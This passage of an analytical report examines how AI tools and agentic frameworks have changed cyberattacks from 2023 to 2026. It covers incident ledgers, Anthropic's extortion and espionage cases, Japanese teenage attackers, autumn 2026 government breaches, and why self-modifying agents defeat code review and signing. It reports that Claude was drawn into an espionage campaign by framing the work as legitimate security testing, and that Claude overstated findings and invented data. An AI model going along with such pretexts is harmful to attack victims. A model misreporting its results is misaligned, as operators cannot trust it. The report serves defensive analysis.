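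Selection can also make skill and risk seem less connected. People with little skill who do little harm are the least likely to attract an investigator's attention, so the records may omit the very cases in which low skill and low risk go together.

Even if the correlation of 0.28 were measured perfectly, it would show that skill has become less important only if the correlation used to be higher, and nobody has a comparable figure for attackers before language models. Script kiddies were already causing damage with other people's programs, so skill and harm may never have been very closely connected.

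Anthropic's summary also reports that the least skilled users worked with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. These figures count only techniques for which people used Claude, so the small gap doesn't show that the two groups were similarly capable. An expert may need help with only a few of the many techniques they can use, while a beginner may ask about everything without being able to carry any of it out.

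### What other evidence suggests about beginners

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which examined several large collections of data from cybercrime communities rather than a company's records, found that AI was not widely lowering the skill barrier for programming tasks specific to cybercrime. Until the end of 2025, people with little skill got less out of AI coding tools than out of ready-made scripts. "Vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI writes it, spread widely in the criminal underground from 2026, but only people who were already skilled used it effectively.

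This could be true even if many low-skilled users ask Claude for advanced help, because asking for help doesn't mean benefiting from it. The underground data may also miss beginners who get everything from a chatbot, since they may have less reason to visit the forums studied.

To find out whether attackers were using AI for anything unusual, Verizon's researchers counted how many existing malicious programs could do what the banned users wanted. They used MITRE's list of known programs and the techniques each one uses. The median was 55, and in less than 2.5 percent of cases there was at most one. An attacker without AI could often have found an existing tool for the same purpose, which limits how much AI added. But a tool has to fit the target, and an AI model can adapt code for a beginner who couldn't do it alone. The researchers conclude that AI is lowering the barrier to well-known techniques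 while leaving rare ones largely out of reach.

They could also compare requests with actual break-ins. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches reported by almost a hundred organizations. Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, yet its share of breaches has barely changed for several years. Attackers may be using AI to write fluent English without fooling any more employees. AI could still be having an effect, since phishing could keep the same share while breaches of every kind became more frequent. The comparison also excludes fraud against private individuals, and the breach data end in November 2025.

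Exploiting software vulnerabilities accounted for another 32 percent of the AI-assisted methods of breaking in. In the breach data, it has become the most common way in, at 31 percent. Verizon's researchers call this combination concerning, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. Companies had also become slower at patching, with the median time to fully fix a critical flaw rising from 32 days to 43.

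### A public ledger of reported incidents

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, runs *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of attacks reported to involve AI. On November 17, 2026, it contained 289 entries going back to January 2023. Each entry covers one operation described by an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), Miessler says he built the ledger to find out how much attackers really use AI. He says it certainly omits some cases and contains errors about others, and he invites corrections.

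The ledger grades each incident by the strength of the evidence that AI was involved. An incident is "confirmed" if the model's maker, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence, such as recovered requests or records from the AI service. It is "strong" if a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code. It is "suspected" if the evidence is thin, secondhand or based on boasts. The ledger lists 146 confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected incidents.

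A high grade means only that somebody used AI, not that AI made much difference. An entry can be confirmed on the word of the company that makes the model, so the ledger isn't fully independent of AI companies' records on their users. Of the 289 incidents, 201 have one independent publisher, 57 have two or more, and 31 are known only through an incident database.

The ledger also records whether AI only assisted a person or carried out part of the attack, on its own or with partial supervision.

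| Year | Reported incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The AI ran on its own in 25 of the 92 cases that involved attack work. Reports of AI merely assisting a person also increased, from 27 in 2024 to 67 in 2025 and 98 in 2026, so a change in labels alone doesn't explain the growth.

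The type of incident has also changed. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces, which criminals used mainly to deceive people. The later entries include many more cases of malware and network intrusion. Part of the increase in the attack work done by AI therefore comes from this change in the mix of incidents, since break-ins give an agent much more to do than frauds.

Miessler's second index, which covers freely available agentic attack frameworks, listed 154 in mid-November. Fourteen had appeared in reports of real attacks by 26 groups, and seven had links to confirmed breaches. Most of the frameworks have no known criminal use, but the index would not include use that went undetected.

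### From an attack to an entry

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five filters between an event and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize that AI played a part, keep a record of it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. Suppose that 1,000 attacks involve AI and that half get through each filter. The database ends up with about 31. If investigators get better at recognizing AI, so that 80 percent get through that filter instead of half, the number rises to 50. The ledger would show 60 percent growth with no additional attacks. (These numbers are invented too.)

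AI is probably easiest to recognize in an attack when its role is largest. An agent that attacks many systems at machine speed attracts attention, and its maker may have a record of every step. An attacker who asks a chatbot to repair a script and then breaks in by hand may leave no sign of AI in the victim's logs. According to the framework, incidents are also more likely to enter a database if they are dramatic, novel or unmistakably AI-related, or if the victims speak English. The 45 percent in the ledger is therefore probably higher than the share among all AI-assisted attacks.

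Changes in reporting over time are harder to correct for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, says public interest in AI increases incident reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. It expects underreporting to be the larger effect. It adds that AI companies' disclosures depend on how much the companies invest in detection and on reporting criteria that may change. A company that hires more investigators can produce more reports even if misuse of its models is falling.

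A single publication can also have a large effect on a small count. The five entries for February 2024 all concern state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and they make up almost a fifth of that year's total. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a separate collection of failures and attacks involving AI agents, has the same problem because its largest source is a single research site. According to the paper on that registry, its counts depend on who publishes and can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen. The registry also gives each campaign one record, regardless of the number of victims. Miessler's ledger likewise counts operations, so a failed attempt to imitate a chief executive's voice counts as much as a break-in at several government agencies.

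The rise from 27 reports to 177 in two years is still too large to dismiss. AI models became far more capable over that period, and the reports came from many publishers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that incident reports rarely allow a confident judgment about whether AI or something else caused a trend. Conclusions about the skill barrier are harder still, because the ledger's column on attack work records how much the AI did, not how much the person knew. An experienced criminal who hands a tedious job to an agent is counted the same way as a beginner who couldn't have done it alone.

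## Attacks in 2025 by people with little training

Incident counts don't show how much each attacker knew, but reports on individual attackers sometimes do. The clearest examples are four cases that became public in 2025. Anthropic used its own records to report two of them, an extortionist with 17 victims and a ransomware seller. The other two, a student in Osaka and three boys who defrauded a phone company, come from Japanese police, mostly through the press. The attackers in all four cases reportedly used AI, but whether they needed it depends on what they could already do and what help they could have bought.

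### Seventeen organizations and one extortionist

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. The Japan Times (2025) also covered the case but relied on Anthropic's account.

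According to Anthropic, Claude itself worked inside the victims' networks, chose which data to take, used stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

Anthropic does not describe the criminal's training, but the person gave Claude a file of preferred methods, which a beginner would be unlikely to have. Anthropic says the file was only a guide and that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions. The person could also have copied the methods from someone else.

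Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge, in an interview quoted by OODA Loop, that one person could now do what might once have taken "a team of sophisticated actors". He did not describe the attacker as a beginner. Anthropic's report describes such attacks as "more difficult and time-consuming", but not impossible, for one person to carry out by hand. The case is therefore good evidence that AI lets one criminal attack more victims, but weak evidence that it replaces training.

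A gang could have done the same work, and a criminal with money could have hired specialists, but partners expect a share of the ransom and any of them might talk to the police. A malware kit would have been a poor substitute because it cannot analyze a victim's financial records to set the ransom.

Anthropic's report does not show that AI supplied skill the criminal lacked, because it does not identify points where the criminal's own methods failed and Claude found another way without being told how. The conversations printed in the report are simulated examples.

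Anthropic found the operation through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning its investigators went looking for misuse. It banned the accounts, but the report mentions no arrests. The company also gave technical details to partners and began building an automated detector for similar activity.

### The ransomware seller

Ransomware is a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. The second case in Anthropic's report is about someone in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, in packages priced from $400 to $1,200.

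According to Anthropic, the seller "does not appear capable" of programming the encryption or the methods for avoiding detection without Claude. The seller also seemed unable to fix faults alone. None of the other three cases includes such a direct claim that the attacker lacked the necessary skill.

The evidence for this claim is stronger on Claude's contribution than on the seller's lack of skill. Anthropic could see what the seller asked for and what Claude wrote, but it had to infer the seller's abilities from the same requests. Heavy reliance on an AI does not by itself prove that someone lacks skill, because people often ask an AI to do things they could do themselves. Another case in the report involves a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware.

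Anthropic banned the seller's account and introduced new ways to detect malware development. Its report doesn't name any buyers or victims, so the harm is unknown, and it doesn't mention any arrests.

Someone who only wanted to extort money could have bought ready-made ransomware in the market this seller had joined. AI may have enabled the seller to supply ransomware rather than just buy it. Without AI, the seller would have had to pay a programmer or resell someone else's product, which takes money or contacts. Old forum posts could help show whether AI made this difference, for example if they revealed that the seller had previously tried and failed to write ransomware or had advertised for a programmer.

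There is better evidence about the offender's background in an earlier Japanese case. *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, describes a man from Kawasaki who created ransomware code in March 2023 with the help of several AI services. He had never worked for an IT company and had no other background likely to have given him the relevant expertise. He told police he wanted to make easy money. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave him a suspended three-year prison sentence.

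Prosecutors charged him with creating the program, which is only one step in an attack. The conviction does not show that he could have broken into a company and run the program there.

### The student in Osaka

On December 4, 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old high school student from Osaka over an attack on Kaikatsu Frontier, which runs a chain of internet cafés. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), police allege that in January he used a program he had created with ChatGPT to obtain about 7.25 million membership records. The company had to suspend some functions of its app. Police have not confirmed any misuse of the data.

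The Hacker News (2026), an online security publication, presented the case as new because the student "wasn't technical", but gave no source for that description. An employee of the security company Chainguard wrote the article, which ends by promoting one of the company's products. Jiji Press had reported on the day of the arrest that the student began learning programming in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition.

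Police had arrested him in November on a separate allegation that he bought Pokémon cards with another person's credit card. The Hacker News article also gives the cards as the motive for the attack, but he told investigators that he found it fun to look for vulnerabilities.

In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, an 18-year-old company employee who was also in high school at the time of the attack. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that he began teaching himself programming in about the third grade and once came third in a cybersecurity competition. He denies some of the allegations.

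Police accuse the 18-year-old of sending more than 7.24 million fraudulent commands to the company's server in three days. That is about 28 per second, too many to send without a program. People could write such programs long before ChatGPT, and two young programmers who had done well in security competitions could plausibly have written this one without it. How much of the program came from ChatGPT is unclear from press reports. It may have supplied a part that the student could not write, or it may only have saved him time.

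The student's program also circulated in a group chat, and the authorities believe others may have taken part, including a boy then in sixth grade. If he did, he may have been the least trained person in any of these cases. He would have got the program from older boys, as script kiddies got theirs from other people before AI.

The student had announced the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. Police discovered his involvement in February 2025 while investigating another group of minors. He has admitted the charges, and his juvenile court hearing was under way in July 2026.

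In a similar case, the attacker gave a rare account of what AI added. In November 2025 a 15-year-old canceled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. According to Hiru News, he told police that he had written the code himself but it ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT for help and finished the program in another programming language. Adnkronos' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026) reports that he had also found the vulnerability himself. Police identified him from communication records. If his account is accurate, AI sped up an attack he could already have carried out.

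### The boys who defrauded Rakuten Mobile

The Rakuten Mobile case became public when Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16, but most of the known fraud took place before 2025. The Japan Times (2025), citing police sources, reports that the boys bought other people's login details and used them to open at least about 2,500 new phone lines in roughly six months from December 2023. They sold the lines for cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million (roughly $50,000) and spent the proceeds on online casinos and game consoles. All three have admitted the allegations.

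The 16-year-old led the development of a program that automated the process. Reports differ on ChatGPT's role. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) reports that the boys used ChatGPT to develop the program, citing the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun and other media. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* also cites Yomiuri, but describes a homemade program that ChatGPT made faster and more efficient.

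A Japan News editorial, reprinted in The Star as *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025), gives two accounts of how the boys made their program. It first says they created it with generative AI, then says they created it and also used ChatGPT to work more efficiently. The editorial credits them with "advanced skills", while The Hacker News says, again without a source, that they had "no coding background". The Hacker News description is hard to reconcile with a 16-year-old leading the development of a program, but the reports do not describe his training.

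Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications examined Rakuten Mobile's part in the fraud. According to its *Administrative Guidance for Rakuten Mobile, Inc* (2025), the company knew by February 27, 2025, that outsiders had gained access to customers' private communication data but did not report it until June 17.

In its letter to the company, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that a group of boys had obtained login details for at least 7,002 existing lines, belonging to 4,609 people. The boys exploited a sign-up process that let existing customers add lines without showing identity documents again. The letter does not mention AI, but this is only weak evidence that AI was unimportant, because the ministry was investigating the company's conduct and not how the boys wrote their program.

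Still, much of what made the fraud possible had nothing to do with programming. The boys had bought the passwords, and the company's identity checks were weak. The program let them repeat the fraud thousands of times.

Some people used services or programs supplied by others, so they didn't need to write a program themselves, with or without AI. Particle.news' *Tokyo Police Arrest Teen Site Operator and Student* describes a website that sold illegally obtained Rakuten lines for cryptocurrency between June and November 2024. Police arrested the 19-year-old who ran it and a 20-year-old student who had used it. The three boys also passed their program on to another teenager, who used it to commit a further crime.

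The Japan Times does not explain how police traced the three boys. Investigators found about 3.3 billion sets of login details and 10,000 sets of credit card information on the boys' computers. Earlier drafts of the program, or dated conversations with ChatGPT, would show more about the AI's role. If the program worked before ChatGPT improved it, the boys could have committed at least a slower version of the fraud without AI.

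### What would show that AI made the difference

The Japanese suspects' youth is not evidence that AI helped them. Nationally, 72 people aged 14 to 19 made up 28 percent of suspects in unauthorized-access cases in 2024, according to Miyagi Prefectural Police's *Cyber News* (2025). Seventeen of them were in junior high school. Many of the offenses exploited passwords that users had chosen or protected carelessly, which takes little technical skill.

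Suspects may play down a chatbot's help to look clever, or exaggerate it to get a lighter punishment. One of the Rakuten boys told police that he wanted attention for a sophisticated crime, so he had a reason to take credit for the work. Press reports also include only a sentence or two of what a suspect said.

Anthropic's records avoid this problem, but they cover only what happened on its own service, not what a user learned elsewhere or got from a friend. Miessler's ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents*, grades the evidence of AI use as "confirmed" for the ransomware seller but only "suspected" for the café and Rakuten cases.

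Investigators often cannot even establish that an attacker used AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one attack as unusual because the attackers left their development tools on a device that the company could examine. Police who seize a suspect's computer are more likely to find drafts and chat records, but they need only enough evidence to prove the crime, so they have little reason to find out whether the suspect could have committed it without AI.

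Even complete records might not settle the question, because lack of skill is not the only thing that stops people. Suppose a student could write an attack program alone in three weeks but would lose interest after one, and a chatbot helps him finish in two days. A test of his programming skill would show that he could write the program without AI, even though the attack would not have happened without it.

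## AI agents that carry out attacks, 2025 to 2026

The extortionist with 17 victims let Claude work inside the victims' networks but kept directing it. Later in 2025, Anthropic found a group that left most of the work to the model. A year later, criminals and spies could download software that organizes attacks in much the same way.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days tracing the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic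 later gave the campaign the maximum risk score in a study of banned accounts.

People chose the targets and built the scaffolding, which divided the operation into small jobs for several copies of Claude and tracked the results. They got Claude to take part by presenting the operation as legitimate security testing. Claude then surveyed the targets, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and sorted through stolen data. At a few points, people approved the use of an exploit, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the choice of data to take.

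Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work. It bases this on the number and timing of requests, which at the busiest moments came several times a second, too fast for a person. In one of two examples Anthropic gives, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The person's share of the working time in these examples is between 1 and 14 percent.

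Tasks that take a small share of the time can still require much of the skill. Deciding whether a finding is real, and whether using it would alert the victim, may take more expertise than hours of searching. The two examples also do not count the time spent building the scaffolding.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A beginner could test a password, but might not recognize that a supposedly secret document is public.

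Outsiders can check little of this account. Anthropic names no victims, does not explain why it attributes the campaign to China, and publishes no technical traces that other investigators could look for. Anthropic also could see only what the group did with Claude.

Anthropic concludes that the barriers to sophisticated attacks "have dropped substantially" and that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. But it also describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the campaign is direct evidence only of what a capable group can do. The case for a lower barrier depends on the group's tools, which were mostly free, standard security programs. The group's own development work went into connecting them to Claude. If somebody published similar software, other attackers would not have to build it.

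Some security companies made bigger claims. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* argued that the campaign "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare" and that the adversary no longer needs a human. Anthropic's account of the points where humans gave approval contradicts the second claim.

### How a framework replaces skill

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker assembled a simpler system of AI agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the case significant for its speed and independence, not for any new technique. The attacker needed some skill to assemble the system and to break into the victim's cloud systems before putting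 the agents to work.

By the autumn, attackers could download a finished framework instead. Developers made many of these frameworks for penetration testers working with a client's permission. The frameworks include some of what a tester learns from experience, such as a sensible order of work, which tool suits which job, and what to try after a failure. The model reads the output of each tool, including error messages that would puzzle a beginner, and chooses the next step.

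Unlike a malware kit, a framework can adapt to an unexpected target. It can also include instructions to change direction when an agent stops making progress. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the testers had to notice for themselves when an agent was stuck.

The user has to set up the framework, choose a victim, sell the data or negotiate a ransom, and avoid arrest. Little of this involves programming.

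The best-known framework, ARTEX, came out in July 2026. The FBI says attackers have used it since at least August, and they reportedly used it in an attack on the European Commission in October. Some intrusions with ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in less than three hours, according to an FBI warning quoted in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026).

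Withdrawing a framework does not stop people who already have it. In November, the company that owned another popular framework discontinued it because attackers were misusing it. One attacker who had been using it had already switched to a modified version of ARTEX. New frameworks also keep appearing. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency counted almost twice as many freely available AI attack tools in late November as in October.

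### Cheap attempts and open-weight models

Cheap AI agents let attackers profit from victims who were not worth attacking before. Suppose a skilled person spends $1,000 worth of time on each attempt and succeeds once in ten tries. Each success costs $10,000 on average, so attacking a small company for $3,000 would lose money. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred tries lowers the average cost of a success to $1,000. The small company is now worth attacking, even though the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the person.

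These figures are invented, but the agent's price is plausible because Sperisen and colleagues' full set of exercises cost less than $20 in model fees. The example also shows a weakness of cheap attacks. The agent fails 99 times for every success, compared with nine times for the person, and each failure gives a defender a chance to notice the attack.

Open-weight models help attackers keep costs down and avoid bans like the one Anthropic imposed on the spies. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike warned that good scaffolding can turn open models such as DeepSeek's into powerful attack tools, as Faisal reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026). Attackers also buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

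Attackers still want closed models even though they can download free ones. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled on underground markets in 2026. Attackers would have little reason to pay more for this access if free models worked just as well. One attacker avoided the expense by running AI services in a victim's cloud account.

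Open-weight models also make attacks harder to investigate. Anthropic had records of what the spies asked for and what Claude did, but when attackers run the model themselves, investigators have to rely on traces in the victim's systems or on servers that the attackers failed to protect.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Between November 16 and December 1, 2026, Google, Microsoft, the European Commission and the Swiss and British governments all reported that attackers had used AI tools or agents.

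| Target | AI's role made public | Reported result | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, apparently French ones in media, entertainment and education | November 16, by Google | Stolen data | Russian-speaking, not named |
| European Commission | November 19, by the Commission | Personnel systems disrupted for more than 10 days | Not named |
| Five Swiss organizations | November 24 to 26, by Switzerland's cybersecurity agency | Four break-ins, no major disruption | Unknown |
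| Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | November 30, by the prime minister | Online services down, some for at least six days | Not named |
| An internet service provider | December 1, by Microsoft | Subscriber records accessed, three more servers compromised | Not named |

Google's evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed on the internet. The server held stolen data and a framework connected to several AI models, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). The framework wrote and launched exploits for recently patched flaws in popular web applications. Google's researchers said it was the first time they had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop".

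Google's description covers finding and exploiting flaws, which are early stages of an attack, although Otto's headline, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), makes it sound like a complete one. The server also held separate scripts for use on websites after a break-in, and the choice of French sites suggests that a person chose the targets. A comment in one of the files described the system as a "pilot". The comments were in Russian, which is evidence of the operator's language but not of a link to a government.

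The framework could write and launch exploits, but it did not prevent the basic mistake of leaving the server exposed, which let investigators see the operator's files.

The case Microsoft described has the most detailed timings. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the intruder was querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, and had malicious programs on three more servers within 13 minutes. The intruder repeatedly changed approach after failures and worked on several tasks at once.

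Microsoft found that the compromised machines had communicated with a server running an agentic attack framework. It cautioned that this does not show how the operator and the AI divided the work. The operator may have directed every important step or only named the target.

The European Commission detected the first signs of the attack on October 22. Payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation were disrupted, partly because the Commission took several services offline to protect them. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand, Martin reports. A spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools, but the Commission did not say which. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, had identified ARTEX, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms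 AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026).

The October attack was the first that the EU had reported involving an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), but the Commission had already disclosed two other breaches that year. Attackers could evidently break into the Commission before ARTEX existed, although the earlier intruders may have been more skilled.

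Three of the five Swiss attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications, and two of those succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized companies were also among the victims and came forward voluntarily. The four successes in five attacks therefore cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed, because a company that finds an intruder in its systems has more reason to contact the authorities than one that blocked an attack or never noticed it.

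In the same week, Italy's incident response team said it had directly observed cases in which AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours.

The British case had the most visible effects but the least public evidence. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, detected suspicious activity on the evening of November 25 and took many online services down the next day. The shutdown affected services including new benefit claims and changes to existing ones, and the department assigned 600 extra staff to its helplines, according to *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026). Regular payments continued. On December 2, AIAIAI.FYI (2026) reported in *DWP restores universal credit online platform* that the website for Universal Credit, the main benefit, was working again but pension services were still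 offline.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of a cyberattack on the British government indicated AI tools, and then said the government was confirming it. In a statement that day, Downing Street said only that the speed and nature "suggested" AI. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human attackers or carried out the attack itself. The department found no evidence that the attackers had taken customer data.

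Speed is weak evidence of AI because ordinary programs are fast too. Rapid changes of approach after each failure, like those Microsoft observed, would be better evidence. The government may have seen such behavior in the department's systems but has published no details. Canada's government also said on November 30 that attackers had used AI against its networks. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* points out that neither country has shown its evidence.

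### Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster

The NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, an assessment of attacks that use agentic frameworks, two days before the British department took its services down. It reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some suffered downtime, and in others the attackers gained a foothold for further activity.

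The NCSC says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). They include default passwords, missing login checks, badly configured systems, and passwords that programmers left in their code. The agents' tools are also familiar. According to the agency, agents have changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. An agent can go from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes, try everything it finds, and learn from each error message.

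This fits a 2025 NCSC forecast that AI tools would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities by 2027 and would increase the number of attacks on unpatched systems.

Agents that try everything produce a lot of traffic, which makes them easier to detect, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter. Italy's response team cautions that even a current agent's individual actions can look like normal use. Defenders therefore have to check the frequency, origin and order of requests, because a thousand requests in a minute are suspicious even if each one looks normal. A company that doesn't monitor its systems will miss both kinds of sign. Even with monitoring, the internet provider's staff would have had only seven minutes to protect the subscriber records.

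The NCSC says established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. It recommends patching known flaws, correcting access settings, limiting how many requests an account can make, and watching for rapid retries, none of which requires buying an AI defense system.

Doing this in time is difficult. If an agent can exploit a flaw a day after the patch appears, a company that takes 43 days to fix it, the median Verizon reports, is exposed for about six weeks. In the past, a company might have gotten away with such a delay because no attacker had time to look at its systems. Martin quotes the NCSC's example of a forgotten key that could once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can find in minutes. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first.

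### Whether the attackers are new

The frameworks could lower the skill barrier even though the NCSC found that they give a "typical threat actor" no new capability. A beginner may have the same free tools as a typical attacker but lack the judgment to use them, and a framework can supply that judgment without adding any new techniques. The NCSC also says that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability".

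Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne told Martin that tools such as ARTEX let attackers exploit vulnerabilities "with less skill than ever before". The autumn cases cannot confirm this, because nobody has published anything about the attackers' training. Google found financially motivated criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with the frameworks, and the FBI also described criminals and state-sponsored groups. Both kinds of attackers were active long before AI agents existed. One of the Chinese groups was building its own framework, which suggests considerable skill.

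Some of the criminals may be beginners, but they would be hard to identify from a victim's records, because an expert and a beginner who run the same framework against the same company could leave much the same traces. To tell them apart, investigators would need the attacker's computer, as in the Japanese cases, or a record of how often the attacker had to intervene.

Google presents the change as more dramatic than the NCSC does. In a heading on *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a page that also promotes its AI security products, Google claims that the era of autonomous attacks has arrived. But Google's researchers agree with much of the NCSC's assessment. They found that the intrusions worked the same way as before, that the frameworks sacrificed stealth for speed, and that many AI-written exploits did not work. The two organizations differ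 mainly on how much weight to give the first cases without human input.

AI-assisted attacks can also exploit previously unknown flaws. Google identified a criminal who used a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) describes this as a first. Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, but the August figure covers a single month and does not show how many of the exploits involved AI.

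On December 1 the NCSC published a more urgent post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest practice network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", told organizations to expose less to the internet, and wants them to patch within hours.

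The two posts are consistent because the November post describes what attackers were doing, often with cheap models and against neglected systems, while the December post describes what the best closed models could do against AISI's hardened network. If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, as in AISI's tests, attackers could in 2027 download models as capable as the two from OpenAI, and old weaknesses might no longer be the only ones that are easy to exploit.

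## Why a program that changes itself is hard to check

Companies run AI agents too, and some of these agents rewrite their own scaffolding. Such agents are hard to secure even when nobody is attacking them, because the usual security methods assume that a program stays the same after somebody has checked it.

### Review, signing and comparison

A software maker normally secures a new version in three steps. First, programmers who did not write the change read it, and automatic tests check that the program still works. Second, the maker signs the approved version. A computer reduces the file to a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the program does, and the maker uses a secret key to turn the hash into a digital signature. Third, the customer's computer verifies the signature with a matching public key before installing the program. It may later compare the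 file's hash with the approved one to detect tampering.

A signature shows that a file is the one the key's owner approved. It doesn't show that the software is safe, so users still depend on the quality of the review. Automatic updates fit this system because the maker can review and sign each one before sending it out.

Suppose the veterinary wholesaler uses an agent to process clinics' orders, and programmers review and sign its code on Monday. That night the agent has trouble with an unusual order form and rewrites its form-reading code. On Tuesday the company is running a program that nobody has reviewed. A more careful review on Monday would have helped little, because the new code depends on the form and on what the language model wrote in response.

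The new version also has no valid signature. The company could refuse to run it, which would end the self-modification, or have a programmer review and sign every version, which is slow if there are dozens a night. It could also give the agent the signing key, but an intruder who controlled the agent could then sign anything.

Comparing hashes also fails when an agent changes its own files every night. On an ordinary server, an unexpected change to a program file is a warning sign, but here an intruder's change looks like another of the agent's own updates. If the company lets the agent edit only its written instructions and not the signed program, the agent's behavior could still change while the program's hash matched, because the instructions also determine what the agent does.

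### Cohen's proof

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, who wrote his doctoral thesis on computer viruses, proved that no program can always judge correctly whether another program is dangerous. A company that replaces its human reviewer with a program therefore cannot count on it to judge every new version correctly.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered one kind of dangerous program. A virus, by his definition, alters other programs so that they include a copy of it, possibly a changed one. He used a proof by contradiction:

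1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. Given the text of any program, it always finishes and correctly answers whether the program is a virus.
2. Somebody could then write a program that contains the detector and runs it on the program's own text.
3. The programmer makes this program do the opposite of what the detector predicts. It spreads if the answer is "not a virus" and does nothing if the answer is "virus".
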